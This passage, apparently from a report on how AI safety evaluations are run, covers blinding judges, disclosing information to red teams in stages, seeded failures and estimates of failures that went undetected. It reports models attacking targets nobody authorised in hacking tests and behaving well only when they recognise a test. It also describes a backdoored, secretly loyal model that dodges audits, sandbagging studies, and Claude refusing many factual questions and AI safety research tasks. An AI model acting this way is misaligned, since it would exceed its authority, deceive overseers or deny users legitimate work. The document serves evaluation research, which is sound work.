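Knowing the system well had not helped Anthropic find the problem before release either. In behavioural tests, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, the model that attacked in 8% of AISI's later runs. In its September assessment, Anthropic admits that its audits gave no warning. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about what was real. The audits had not produced the behaviour, so judges had no chance to explain it away. Faulty or permissive tests,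 including some by an outside partner, exposed it by accident. By the time it published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

An independent review may clarify how well Anthropic judged its incidents. METR has agreed to investigate all four, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic has promised it wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts of the GitHub attack. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from either review.

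### Telling knowledge from interest

METR's reviews could be especially useful because METR would have much of the developer's knowledge without the developer's commercial interest. Readers cannot use the October reports to separate the effects of knowledge and commercial interest, because Anthropic knew how it had trained the model and also had a product to protect, while AISI had neither that knowledge nor a product.

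A controlled comparison would need four groups of people to judge the same transcripts. Half would be outsiders and half the developer's staff, and within each half, some would read the design documents first. The staff who did not read them would have to come from other parts of the company, so that they knew whose model it was but little about its design. Here are some invented results:

| Judges | Failures flagged without design documents | Failures flagged with design documents |
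|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 20 | 17 |
| Developer's staff | 15 | 12 |

Researchers who compared only informed staff with naive outsiders would find a gap of eight failures and could attribute it to either the documents or working for the developer. Comparing all four groups shows that the documents account for three of the eight and working for the developer accounts for five. Planted failures, as in an auditing game, would help show whether the missing flags were real failures or false alarms.

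A simpler experiment would keep the judges' knowledge the same and change only the name on the transcript. Researchers would tell some OpenAI staff that a set of answers came from an OpenAI model, and tell others that the same answers came from Claude. If the verdicts differed, knowledge of design documents could not be the reason. The difference might still come from a model's reputation rather than loyalty to an employer, so outsiders should also judge the same labelled answers. Experienced staff might also recognise their own model's style and ignore the label.

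Even informed outsiders have a stake in the results. An evaluator may want the developer to keep granting access, or may gain attention from a dramatic finding. A rival company has technical knowledge and a reason to want bad results, so having competitors test each other's systems does not remove conflicts of interest.

### When a judge needs to know the design

Developers can reply that some behaviour looks like a failure only to someone who doesn't know what they intended. In one conversation from the instruction-conflict test, the system message told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. All the models OpenAI tested dropped the poetry in emergencies like this and gave direct advice. The test counted this as a failure, but OpenAI rightly considers it a success. A judge can reach that conclusion without private design documents,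 using only the general rule that safety comes before style.

In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy without web search, Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. They made fewer false statements than o3 but also gave fewer correct answers. Whether so many refusals are a failure depends partly on how cautious Anthropic wanted Claude to be. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models also often refused tasks in AI safety research. An outsider can see that these refusals are inconvenient, but can't tell from the transcript alone whether the developer wanted them.

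Judges may also need to know what the designers of a test intended. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, Opus 4.7 realised its target was a real company and assumed the company was a legitimate part of the exercise. The instructions didn't say which systems the model could attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked far less often. A judge who didn't know what the instructions had left out might have taken the original attack for open defiance.

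These cases support giving judges a written statement of what the system should do and what the test permits, but not the developer's explanations of particular failures. The developer should write the statement before the test, because afterwards they can call almost any behaviour intentional.

A published statement can also make outsiders stricter. cheema quotes Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and asks it to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. By that standard, a model fails if it behaves well only when it recognises a test, even if every test transcript looks fine.

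## How can the judging of findings be blinded?

A judge can work without the developer's explanations only if somebody else handles them. Forensic laboratories have the same problem, because someone there has to talk to the police. Research listed by NCJRS, the US Justice Department's library of criminal justice research, covers three solutions. A *case manager* can learn everything about the case and give the examiner only what the analysis requires. The laboratory can release information in a set order, so that the examiner makes the key judgements before reading anything that might bias them. A second examiner who hasn't seen the biasing information can also repeat the first one's judgements.

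### Separating searchers from judges

An AI evaluation can use a case manager too. Searchers produce the transcripts, using as much inside knowledge as they need. The case manager removes the searchers' comments and gives the transcripts to other people, or to an AI with no memory of the search, to judge. This way, a searcher who has spent days on an attack doesn't decide whether it worked.

The case manager could still bias the results by choosing which transcripts to pass on, so they should send all of them or a random sample. The arrangement also slows the search, because attackers usually build on whatever worked last time and can't wait a week for a verdict. The attackers can make provisional judgements to guide their own work, as long as only the judges' verdicts count in the report.

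### Removing the labels

*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to mask AI outputs. Its procedure removes identifying information, gives each response an anonymous label, shuffles the order separately for each judge, and stores the key to the labels where the judges can't see it. A safety evaluation should also remove the model's version, the status of its mitigations and the name of the team that produced the transcript. These details may appear in file paths, dates and the model's remarks about itself.

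Some labels affect scores much more than others. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four AI models scored strategies for defending computer networks. When the researchers labelled a weak strategy "optimal defender", it often scored higher than the truly optimal one. Model names have had less consistent effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ratings of how informative an answer was rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when a false label attributed it to the judge's own model. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding names did not reduce judges' favouritism towards their own answers. Eight models each ranked all eight models' answers to 200 medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15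 positions higher when names were visible.

Mitigation status may be the most important thing to hide from the judge. A label such as "after safety training" is probably closer to the label "optimal", which states a verdict, than to a model's name, from which the judge can only infer one.

### Comparing versions with and without mitigations

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should test a model with and without its mitigations and report both results, to show how well the mitigations work and what an attacker could get if they failed. The researchers had no access to unmitigated models, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45%. When the questions were turned into realistic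 dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them, while o1 and Gemini each complied with fewer than 15%. o1 and Gemini look similar on compliance alone, but o1 would be more dangerous if someone got past its safeguards, because it scored higher on the chemistry questions.

A developer that has a system both with and without its mitigations can send each version the same prompts, remove the labels and give judges all the transcripts in random order. If the judges knew which version produced a transcript, they might read an ambiguous answer charitably when the mitigations were on and suspiciously when they were off. The mitigations would then look more effective than they are.

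Some transcripts can't be masked because a filter has replaced the model's answer with a standard message. A program can count these and keep them from the judges, but they must still be included in the total used to calculate the failure rate. Suppose each arm has 1,000 prompts. The filter blocks 700 answers in the mitigated arm, and the judges find failures in 30 of the other 300. In the unmitigated arm, they find failures in 100 of 1,000. If the developer leaves out the blocked answers, both arms have a 10% failure rate and the filter seems useless. Including them lowers the mitigated arm's rate to 3%.

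For its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and security try to get help with planning violent attacks from gpt-5-thinking and the older o3, side by side and with the names hidden. They rated the newer model safer 65.1% of the time. But the same people did both the searching and the judging. OpenAI attributes the result partly to a difference in how much detail the models gave, and that difference might have helped testers familiar with o3 to recognise its responses.

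### Adding transcripts with known answers

The case manager can test the judges' accuracy, which masking doesn't measure, by mixing in *seeded failures* (transcripts known to contain a failure) and decoys (transcripts known to be acceptable). Auditing games use decoy models for the same purpose. Forensic examiners can face a similar test in an *evidence line-up*, which *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes as matching a trace to the right sample among several foils.

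The share of seeded failures that judges flag estimates their hit rate, *h*, and the share of decoys they flag estimates their false-alarm rate, *a*. If they flag a fraction *f* of the real transcripts, the estimated share containing failures is

(*f* − *a*) / (*h* − *a*).

Suppose the judges flag 40 of 50 seeded failures, 5 of 100 decoys and 80 of 1,000 real transcripts. The estimated failure rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. That is about 40 real failures, of which the judges caught 32, and the other 48 flags were false alarms. When failures are rare, this estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 2%, which 100 decoys can't rule out, there would be about 77 failures. An evaluator should therefore usually spend more of the budget on decoys than on seeded failures.

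Seeding also hides how common failures are. A judge who has heard that the last team found almost nothing has less reason to approve transcripts without careful reading if an unknown number of failures have been added. Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* describes how physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory used the same method. They could study all their data without knowing the true count, because the data included an unknown number of false events.

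The false events have to look real. Klein and Roodman note that genuine detector events from a similar source are often more convincing than simulations. For AI judges, real failures from earlier tests are likewise better than staff-written ones, although an older model's style may reveal that they were planted. Seeding takes up judges' time. It can also make them flag too readily if the failures are much more common than in normal work, though the decoys should reveal this.

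### Giving the judge the rules before the reasons

A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print eventually, but seeing it may lead them to find matching details in the smudge from the crime scene. Linear sequential unmasking reduces this risk by making the examiner analyse the smudge and record the result before seeing the suspect's print. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because of circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

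An earlier version of the method let examiners change their first analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, note that documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. They also want examiners to state their confidence at the start. Revising a tentative judgement is easy to justify, but reversing a confident one might require a blind review by someone else.

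*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) has a worksheet that laboratories can use to apply it in casework.

The same ordering can separate the rules in a developer's policy from the reasons for them. Suppose an AI travel assistant books a non-refundable flight for €900 without asking the customer.

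| Step | What the judge receives | What the judge records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The transcript | Probably a failure, because the assistant spent a lot without permission. Confidence: medium |
| 2 | The rules: the assistant may spend up to €1,000 without asking, but must state the cancellation terms first | Still a failure, but for a different reason: it never stated the terms |
| 3 | The designers' explanation: training for shorter replies makes the assistant leave out terms | No change to the verdict. The explanation goes into the report as a possible cause |

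The judge should be able to change the verdict at step 2, since the rules determine what counts as a failure. At step 3, the judge could add failures but could withdraw one only after review by a second judge who has seen only the transcript and the rules. Earlier teams' verdicts can strongly bias the judge and are weak evidence of whether this booking broke a rule, so the judge should see them last or not at all.

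Reading every transcript in all three steps is slow. Evaluators who send only some transcripts on to step 2 should include a random sample of those that pass step 1, along with the suspicious ones, because some failures look innocent until the judge knows the rules. For example, few judges would have objected at step 1 if the assistant had booked a €40 train ticket without stating the terms.

### Fixing the analysis before revealing the result

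Evaluators can also bias a result after the judges have finished, when they decide which transcripts to exclude and how serious a failure must be to count. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring the harmfulness of the same outputs. The choice of method and cut-off could change the attack success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. A developer who knows which model is which can pick the method that gives the more favorable result without realizing that this is why they chose it.

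Physicists guard against bias with *blind analysis*, in which they make every choice about the data while part of the data or the result is hidden. In 1932, Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees but not exactly that, and did not learn the actual angle until he had finished everything else.

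Small biases in how experimenters select data can add up to a false signal. Klein and Roodman imagine an experiment with 2,500 events and ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of them. If the experimenters tune each rule to keep just 1% more of the events where they hope to see a signal, random background will produce an apparent signal about three standard deviations high.

Modern experiments often use a computer to hide the result from the researchers. In the KTeV experiment on particle decay, a program added a secret number to the result and randomly reversed its sign, so the physicists couldn't tell whether a correction was moving it towards the value they expected. They removed the sign reversal first, and revealed the final result only a week before publishing it.

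In an AI evaluation, a data manager could label the mitigated and unmitigated arms A and B without telling the analysts which is which. The analysts would then settle the exclusions, the cut-off and the statistical test. If the mitigations work well, though, the mitigated arm will be obvious because it has fewer failures. The manager can obscure this by adding a different secret number of artificial failures to each arm and removing them at the end.

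Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind technique works when people identify signals by inspecting events one at a time, which is how most judges find failures in transcripts. Blind analysis therefore can't replace masking, which protects individual verdicts. Blind analysis may also delay unexpected findings. One physicist spent so long reducing the background in a search for a rare decay that he missed a signal he could have seen on the first day. Evaluators can avoid such delays by leaving part of the data open for anyone to explore. They can also correct mistakes after the reveal, if the report lists every change made then.

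MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) want other sciences to adopt blind analysis. They see motivation as one of the main obstacles to this, because the method can make it harder to get the result one wants. A developer close to a launch date has the same reason to avoid it.

### When the text gives away its source

Masking fails if judges can recognise a model from its writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When every word was replaced by "xxx", leaving only the layout, it was still right 73.1% of the time. The program could also tell a model's writing from that of the same model before it was trained to follow instructions, with 96.8% accuracy. Of these tests, this one is the closest to comparing a model with and without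 safety training, though the two versions differ in many other ways. The program had learnt from about 10,000 texts per model, so a human judge would probably do much worse.

Rewriting the transcripts only partly hides which model wrote them. Sun and colleagues' program still identified the source of 91.4% of texts after another model had paraphrased them. Summarizing the texts reduced this to 58.1%, but a summary may leave out the sentence that makes an answer dangerous.

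Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had AI judges choose between their own answers and another model's. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise that answer as its own, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. But when the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, the bias grew. With no difference in style left, the judge seems to have chosen the answer it agreed with.

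A safer approach is to standardise the layout, count stock refusals separately and leave the rest of the wording unchanged. The judge should also come from a different model family from the system under test. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several families.

### Testing whether the blinding held

Evaluators can find out how much the judges worked out by asking them to guess each transcript's arm, with "don't know" as an option. The question should come after the verdict, so that it doesn't set them looking for clues. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain a measure that suits this purpose, the Bang blinding index. For each arm,

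blinding index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers.

The index is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Here is an invented example with 100 transcripts in each arm:

| Arm | Correct | Incorrect | Don't know | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With mitigations | 60 | 15 | 25 | 0.45 |
| Without mitigations | 35 | 30 | 35 | 0.05 |

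Researchers often take values between −0.2 and 0.2 to indicate successful blinding, or between −0.3 and 0.3 if they are less strict, but these limits are only conventions. In the example, blinding has failed in the mitigated arm, perhaps because the judges recognise how the model declines requests.

The blinding indices for a trial's two arms need to be read together. In one acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, giving an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real, giving an index of −0.81. Nearly everyone guessed real acupuncture, so the guesses revealed little about who had received which treatment. Blinding can also work well when one arm is an AI system. When cardiologists guessed whether software or a technician had made the first reading of a heart scan, the indices were 0.07 and 0.09.

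A high index can mean that judges recognized the version by its style, or that they inferred it from the failures themselves. A judge who has just read instructions for making a weapon will naturally guess that the mitigations were off. To separate the two explanations, evaluators can include harmless requests that both versions should answer properly. If judges can still tell the versions apart on those requests, they must be using some clue other than the failures.

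In most medical trials, researchers never check whether the blinding worked, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. AI evaluators should ask judges to report anything they learnt by accident, as Taylor and colleagues required auditors to do in their sandbagging game.

### Does a judge without context make more mistakes?

Blinded judges can still have the context they need. A chemist can judge whether a recipe for a toxin would work without knowing which model wrote it, and with sequential unmasking the judge does get the rules.

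The objection is stronger for people who collect evidence. *Decision-making at the crime scene* finds it unclear how sequential unmasking would work for crime scene investigators, who start with no context and have to decide what to examine. Someone judging a finding works from a finished transcript, so this difficulty mainly affects the people who search for findings.

Even where context does reduce the number of errors, it can increase the ones that matter most. Suppose a blinded judge flags 70% of seeded failures and 10% of decoys, while a judge with the full briefing flags 60% and 4%. The briefing has made the judge slightly more skilled, with d′ rising from 1.8 to 2.0, but also much more reluctant, with c rising from 0.38 to 0.75. In 1,000 transcripts with 50 failures, their errors would be:

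| Judge | False alarms | Failures missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 95 | 15 | 110 |
| Fully briefed | 38 | 20 | 58 |

The blinded judge makes almost twice as many errors but misses fewer failures. Rereading the flagged transcripts with access to the rules can clear many of the false alarms, but it can't find failures that the first reading missed.

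## How can red teams be given information in stages?

A judge can do without most inside knowledge, but a tester who never learns how a filter works may never find the gap in it. Testers also can't forget what they have read, so an evaluator who wants to see what they find both with and without inside knowledge has to start without it and record the results before disclosing anything. This is called *staged disclosure*. The plan for Anthropic's first auditing game included a simple version, in which teams would explore freely before learning one symptom of the flaw.

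### Three stages and three logs

A full protocol for a red team could look like this:

| Stage | What the testers know | What they do at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what an ordinary user can see | Freeze the first log |
| 2 | Also the mitigations: which filters exist, what they examine, what the model learnt to refuse | Reread earlier transcripts, freeze the second log |
| 3 | Also the training data and design intent | Reread earlier transcripts, freeze the third log |

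Each entry in a log contains the transcript, the tester's reason for calling it a failure, and ratings of severity and confidence. Testers should also record what they tried without success and how long they spent on it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a short list means the system is safer or the testers spent less time searching. Someone outside the team freezes the log by storing a dated copy that the testers can't edit. Testers should still tell the developer about dangerous findings immediately.

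The testers should have the same access throughout. If the developer explained a filter and switched it off on the same day, nobody could tell whether the explanation or the extra access had led to the new findings. Extra access can come in a fourth stage.

Rereading first-stage transcripts helps separate the effect of knowledge on producing failures from its effect on recognising them. A tester who has just read the policy may notice a leaked system prompt in one of these transcripts, which shows that the briefing improved recognition. Another tester may want to withdraw an early finding because the designers intended the behaviour. The finding stays in the first log, and the blinded judges decide whether it counts.

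Testers learn the design intent last because it is the information most likely to lead them to excuse what they see. Knowing about the mitigations mainly helps them decide where to look.

### What the difference between two logs measures

The second log can differ from the first for reasons other than the disclosure of the mitigations. By then the testers have had more time and practice, which should help them find more failures, but they have also already found the easy ones, which should leave fewer to find. The second phase of the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game had this problem.

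A second team that stays naive throughout shows what would have happened without the disclosures. Here are some invented counts of new types of failure:

| Team | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 20 | 14 | 9 |
| Naive throughout | 20 | 8 | 5 |

Judging by its own logs, the staged team did worse after learning about the mitigations, but the comparison with the naive team suggests that the disclosure added six types. The gap in the third stage is four, but that doesn't isolate what the training data and design intent contributed, because the testers were still using what they knew about the mitigations. Measuring that contribution would take a third team that learns only about the mitigations.

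A simpler arrangement is to run two teams in parallel, one naive and one informed from the first day. Both have the same time and practice, and the test takes no longer than usual. But if the informed team is more skilled, its advantage can't be distinguished from an effect of the briefing. With staging, evaluators can check for this in the first log, which records what each team found before any briefing. If one team had found 20 types and the other 11, they were probably not equally skilled. With either arrangement, one team of each kind is too few to show that the briefing caused the difference.

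### Estimating what both teams missed

Two teams that work separately can also help estimate how many failures neither has found. The method comes from ecology, where the Danish scientist C. G. J. Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. A researcher catches some fish, marks them and lets them go. If 60% of a second catch carry marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of all the fish. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992.

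Suppose one red team finds 30 failures, the other finds 20, and 12 are the same. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all the failures, the total is

30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50.

Together the teams have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38, so about 12 remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. Douglas Chapman's version corrects for small-sample bias and gives (31 × 21 ÷ 13) − 1, or about 49. The 95% interval runs from about 37 to 61, although the total can't be below the 38 already found. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated code inspections under 48 sets of conditions and found Chapman's version the best of six for deciding whether to inspect the code again. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which used data from actual inspections,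 concluded that no such method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Both findings can be right, since an estimate may be too rough to give the number of remaining flaws but good enough to show that another inspection is worthwhile.

The method can work well on real records. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, applied it to deaths at work in Norway. The labour inspectorate recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246 deaths in total. A search of four registers also found 246. The exact match was partly luck, because pairing the inspectorate's records with the welfare agency's register gave an estimate of 265, and all four registers may have missed some deaths.

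The formula assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the first team found it. Red teams will often violate this assumption. Suppose a system has 100 failures, half in its filters and half in how the model handles long conversations. In the cases below, each team finds 50 of them.

| How the teams search | Shared | Estimated total | Actually found |
|---|---|---|---|
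| Each finds 50% of both kinds | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| Each finds 80% of the filter failures and 20% of the conversation failures | 34 | 74 | 66 |
| One finds 80% and 20%, the other 20% and 80% | 16 | 156 | 84 |

In the second row, the teams have the same habits, so they keep finding the same failures. The developer would believe that only eight failures remained when there were 34. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise report that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, and that this makes the estimate too low. Two red teams that have read the same published jailbreaks would probably have this problem, as would two AI attackers built on the same model.

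In the third row, the teams search in different ways and their findings overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. This could happen with a naive and an informed team. In the study of nine web applications, code review found 71 flaws and the attack tool found 39, with 19 in common. The formula would put the total at about 146, although the two methods together found only 91, partly because the tool could not detect some flaws.

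Evaluators can't tell from two teams alone whether the overlap in the teams' findings is misleading. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. Successive logs from one team don't count as separate sources, because testers have no reason to report the same failure twice.

### When two failures count as one

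Gjertsen and colleagues could match deaths across registers by each person's 11-digit identity number, but failures have no such number. If one team gets a forbidden answer in Welsh and the other gets one in Irish, someone has to decide whether these are two separate failures or one failure of a filter that works only in English. If a stricter matching rule reduced the shared failures in the earlier example from 12 to 6, the estimated total would double to 100.

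*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) credits an AI model with rediscovering a known bug in ordinary software only if the model identifies the bug's location, its root cause, the input that triggers it and a plausible impact. People check this by hand because keyword matching can confuse two bugs in the same file.

A failure in a language model often has no identifiable location. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests several alternatives, including treating a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not stop it. By that rule, the Welsh and Irish answers are one type if a single repair to the filter would block both. This is useful to developers, but they may not know which failures a repair will stop until they have built it.

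Evaluators can also develop the types as they go. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), people read a small random sample of failures and drafted a list of types. A language model then sorted the rest, labelling anything that fitted no type as "other". The researchers added new types and repeated the process until no more appeared. In a comparison of red teams, the people grouping the failures should not know which team found each one.

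Once failures are sorted into types, evaluators can use the types to decide when to end the naive stage. A classic method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 2,000 tests have produced six such types, the estimate is 0.3%. However, testers who check the estimate after every test and stop as soon as it looks low will tend to stop when it is low by chance. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the chance of finding a new type that stays valid however often testers check it.

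Their method needs independent tests that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. A red-teamer who builds each attack on the last isn't running independent tests, so the limit is better suited to automated tests that run alongside the naive team. The limit also ignores severity, so a 0.3% chance of something new could mean a chance of a rude reply or of working instructions for a weapon.

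### Randomising the briefing

The staged protocol becomes an experiment if researchers randomly assign what each tester learns. All the testers would start naive. After the first log, half of them, chosen at random, would read about the mitigations. The others would get a sham briefing with general facts about AI filters but nothing about this system's. Everyone would have the same access, time, pay and list of harms.

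The sham briefing matters because reading any briefing may change how people search. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) uses this approach with AI agents, which attempt the same question with no extra information, real information or sham information. Comparing the real and sham conditions isolates the effect of the content. A briefing's length may also affect results. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment on red-team instructions, attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. The researchers did not assign length at random, so other features of the instructions may explain some of these differences.

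Blinded judges would then assess the findings. Where possible, they should see only the harmful request and the model's reply, because an attack designed around a particular filter would reveal that its author had inside knowledge.

The main outcomes would be the number of confirmed types of failure, the kinds of harm they involve and their severity. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has two other measures worth using: the rate of false alarms in a sample that experts check, and whether a failure can be triggered again. With so many outcomes, one may differ between the groups by chance, so the researchers should name the most important one in advance.

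Researchers should also count types for each group as a whole, because averages per tester can hide a narrower search. Twenty informed testers might find six types each but only 25 different ones in total, while 20 naive testers might find four each but 40 in total. To see whether chance could explain such a gap, they can repeatedly reshuffle the testers into two random groups and count how often a gap that large appears.

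### Why testers count and prompts don't

In this experiment, researchers randomise testers, so the sample size is the number of testers. One person's prompts resemble each other because they reflect the same skills and favourite tricks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which had about 300 red-teamers, accounted for this by giving each person a separate baseline in the statistical model. If testers share ideas as they work, the whole team counts as one unit.

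Kaur gives the standard correction for similar prompts. If each tester writes *m* prompts and the correlation between one tester's results is ρ, researchers should divide the total number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Suppose 20 testers write 100 prompts each and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 10.9, so the 2,000 prompts carry about as much information as 183 independent ones. That equivalent would never exceed 200 no matter how many more prompts these 20 people wrote, so the only way to get past 200 is to add testers.

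A recent study gives some idea of how many testers an experiment would need. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people attacked language models in sessions of about 45 minutes. They averaged 4.1 attempts and 2.6 successes each. Assume that the number of successes has a standard deviation of 2 across testers. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

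15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

testers. If the briefing raised successes by half, from 2.6 to 3.9, that would be about 38 people per group. If it raised them by a quarter, it would be about 149.

Few organisations could recruit 300 specialists, but researchers can reduce the number needed by using each tester's log from the naive stage to adjust for skill. If scores in the first two stages have a correlation of 0.7, this adjustment cuts the number from 149 per group to about 76. Even so, an experiment with expert red-teamers might detect only large effects. Crowd workers are easier to recruit, but may make less use of a technical briefing.

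### Giving AI red-teamers different briefings

Using AI agents avoids much of the recruitment problem, because researchers can rerun the same agent with different briefings. Pal and colleagues varied what AI attackers knew about Uber's filter, and AuditBench ran its auditor with and without the results of an earlier audit.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) has the most detailed set of briefings. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of an open model to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. They tested the models with sets of fixed prompts and with Petri, the automated auditor, at five levels of knowledge.

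| What the auditor knew | Result |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | No detections |
| They can also be secretly loyal to someone | No detections |
| The above, and what activates the loyalty | No detections |
| The possibility of loyalty, and the politician's name | Fixed prompts exposed it 0–17% of the time |
| Both the name and what activates it | Petri brought out the behaviour in 40–50% of audits |

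Some pieces of information helped much more than others. Knowing what activated the loyalty didn't help by itself, while knowing the name helped a little. Full knowledge also led to false alarms. Even before the smallest model had received the harmful training, 70% of Petri's audits of it contained output that looked loyal.

Lamerton and Roger dealt with this by giving the auditor false names. With full knowledge, the fixed prompts exposed apparent loyalty to the real politician 18% of the time, compared with 4–8% for four others. The false names served as a control, showing how much apparent loyalty the questions alone could produce. But the samples were small, with 30 answers per technique and 20 Petri audits for each model at each level. People wrote the fixed prompts, so those results are weak evidence of how an AI agent would use the information to plan its own search.

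*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) varied the tools and data that an auditing agent had for spotting models with harmful extra training. With false alarms on 1% of harmless models, the agent caught 23.1% of the harmful ones using the training data alone, 1.4% by only questioning the models, and 20.3% using both. With one large set of tools it caught 4.2%, and when it could also run code it caught 56.2%. That jump is probably misleading, because at a 5% false-alarm rate the agent caught 59.5% without running code and 60.1% with it. A few harmless models that looked very suspicious may have caused most of the difference. Researchers who compare briefings should therefore report results at several false-alarm rates.

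None of these studies compared three red-teaming agents, one fully naive, one told about the mitigations and one given a sham briefing, and then had blinded judges sort the failures by type and severity. Such an experiment would cost little compared with a trial using human participants. The researchers would need to report how often the agent refused to attack in each condition. They would also need to check what the agent already knew about the system, because its training data might include published descriptions of it.

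Restarting one agent 1,000 times gives a precise answer for that agent and target, but the result may not hold for others, so the researchers should use several agents and several targets.

### What staging costs

Staging takes time that developers may not have before a release. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Practice of System Penetration Testing* (2025) describes testing without inside knowledge as slower and more likely to miss vulnerabilities, and fully informed testing as almost eliminating the risk of missing any. The second claim is too optimistic, since the reviewer who read the code of the nine web applications missed 20 flaws. Still, a red team that spends the first of its three weeks without inside information loses a third of its time for informed searching. The financial cost of that lost time is hard to estimate. Feffer and colleagues, in their earlier review of red-teaming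 exercises, found no case study that reported its complete financial costs.

The more serious risk is that the naive stage misses a severe failure and the developer releases the system before the later stages are complete. A developer should therefore commit in advance to finishing the informed search, whatever the naive stage finds. If the danger is great or the schedule is short, it would be safer to start an informed team on the first day and run a small naive team beside it. The developer will want to fix what the informed team finds straight away, so the naive team should work on an unchanged copy to keep both teams testing the same system.

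Teams in the same building may also talk to each other. If a fifth of the naive testers learn what the informed testers know, and use it equally well, the measured effect of the briefing shrinks by a fifth. Recruiting one team from outside would help, as Taylor and colleagues concluded after their sandbagging game. Researchers can also ask the naive testers at the end what they believe about the mitigations and how they learned it. A tester who inferred from blocked messages that there was a filter is still naive, because any user could do the same.

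## What do evaluators get told today, and what do the rules require?

Developers already control what outside testers learn about a system, mostly to protect trade secrets and save staff time. Staged disclosure would use the same control to reduce bias, and would add a record of who learned what. Current practice and rules provide parts of this approach.

### What outside testers receive

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of system that testers might get: an early model without mitigations, a pre-release model with some of them, a pre-release model with most of them, or the product that the public uses. Testing an early model helps the developer understand the basic risks, but the findings may be out of date by release. Only the released product has every protection, including action against users who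 break the rules, but the public already has access to it when that testing takes place.

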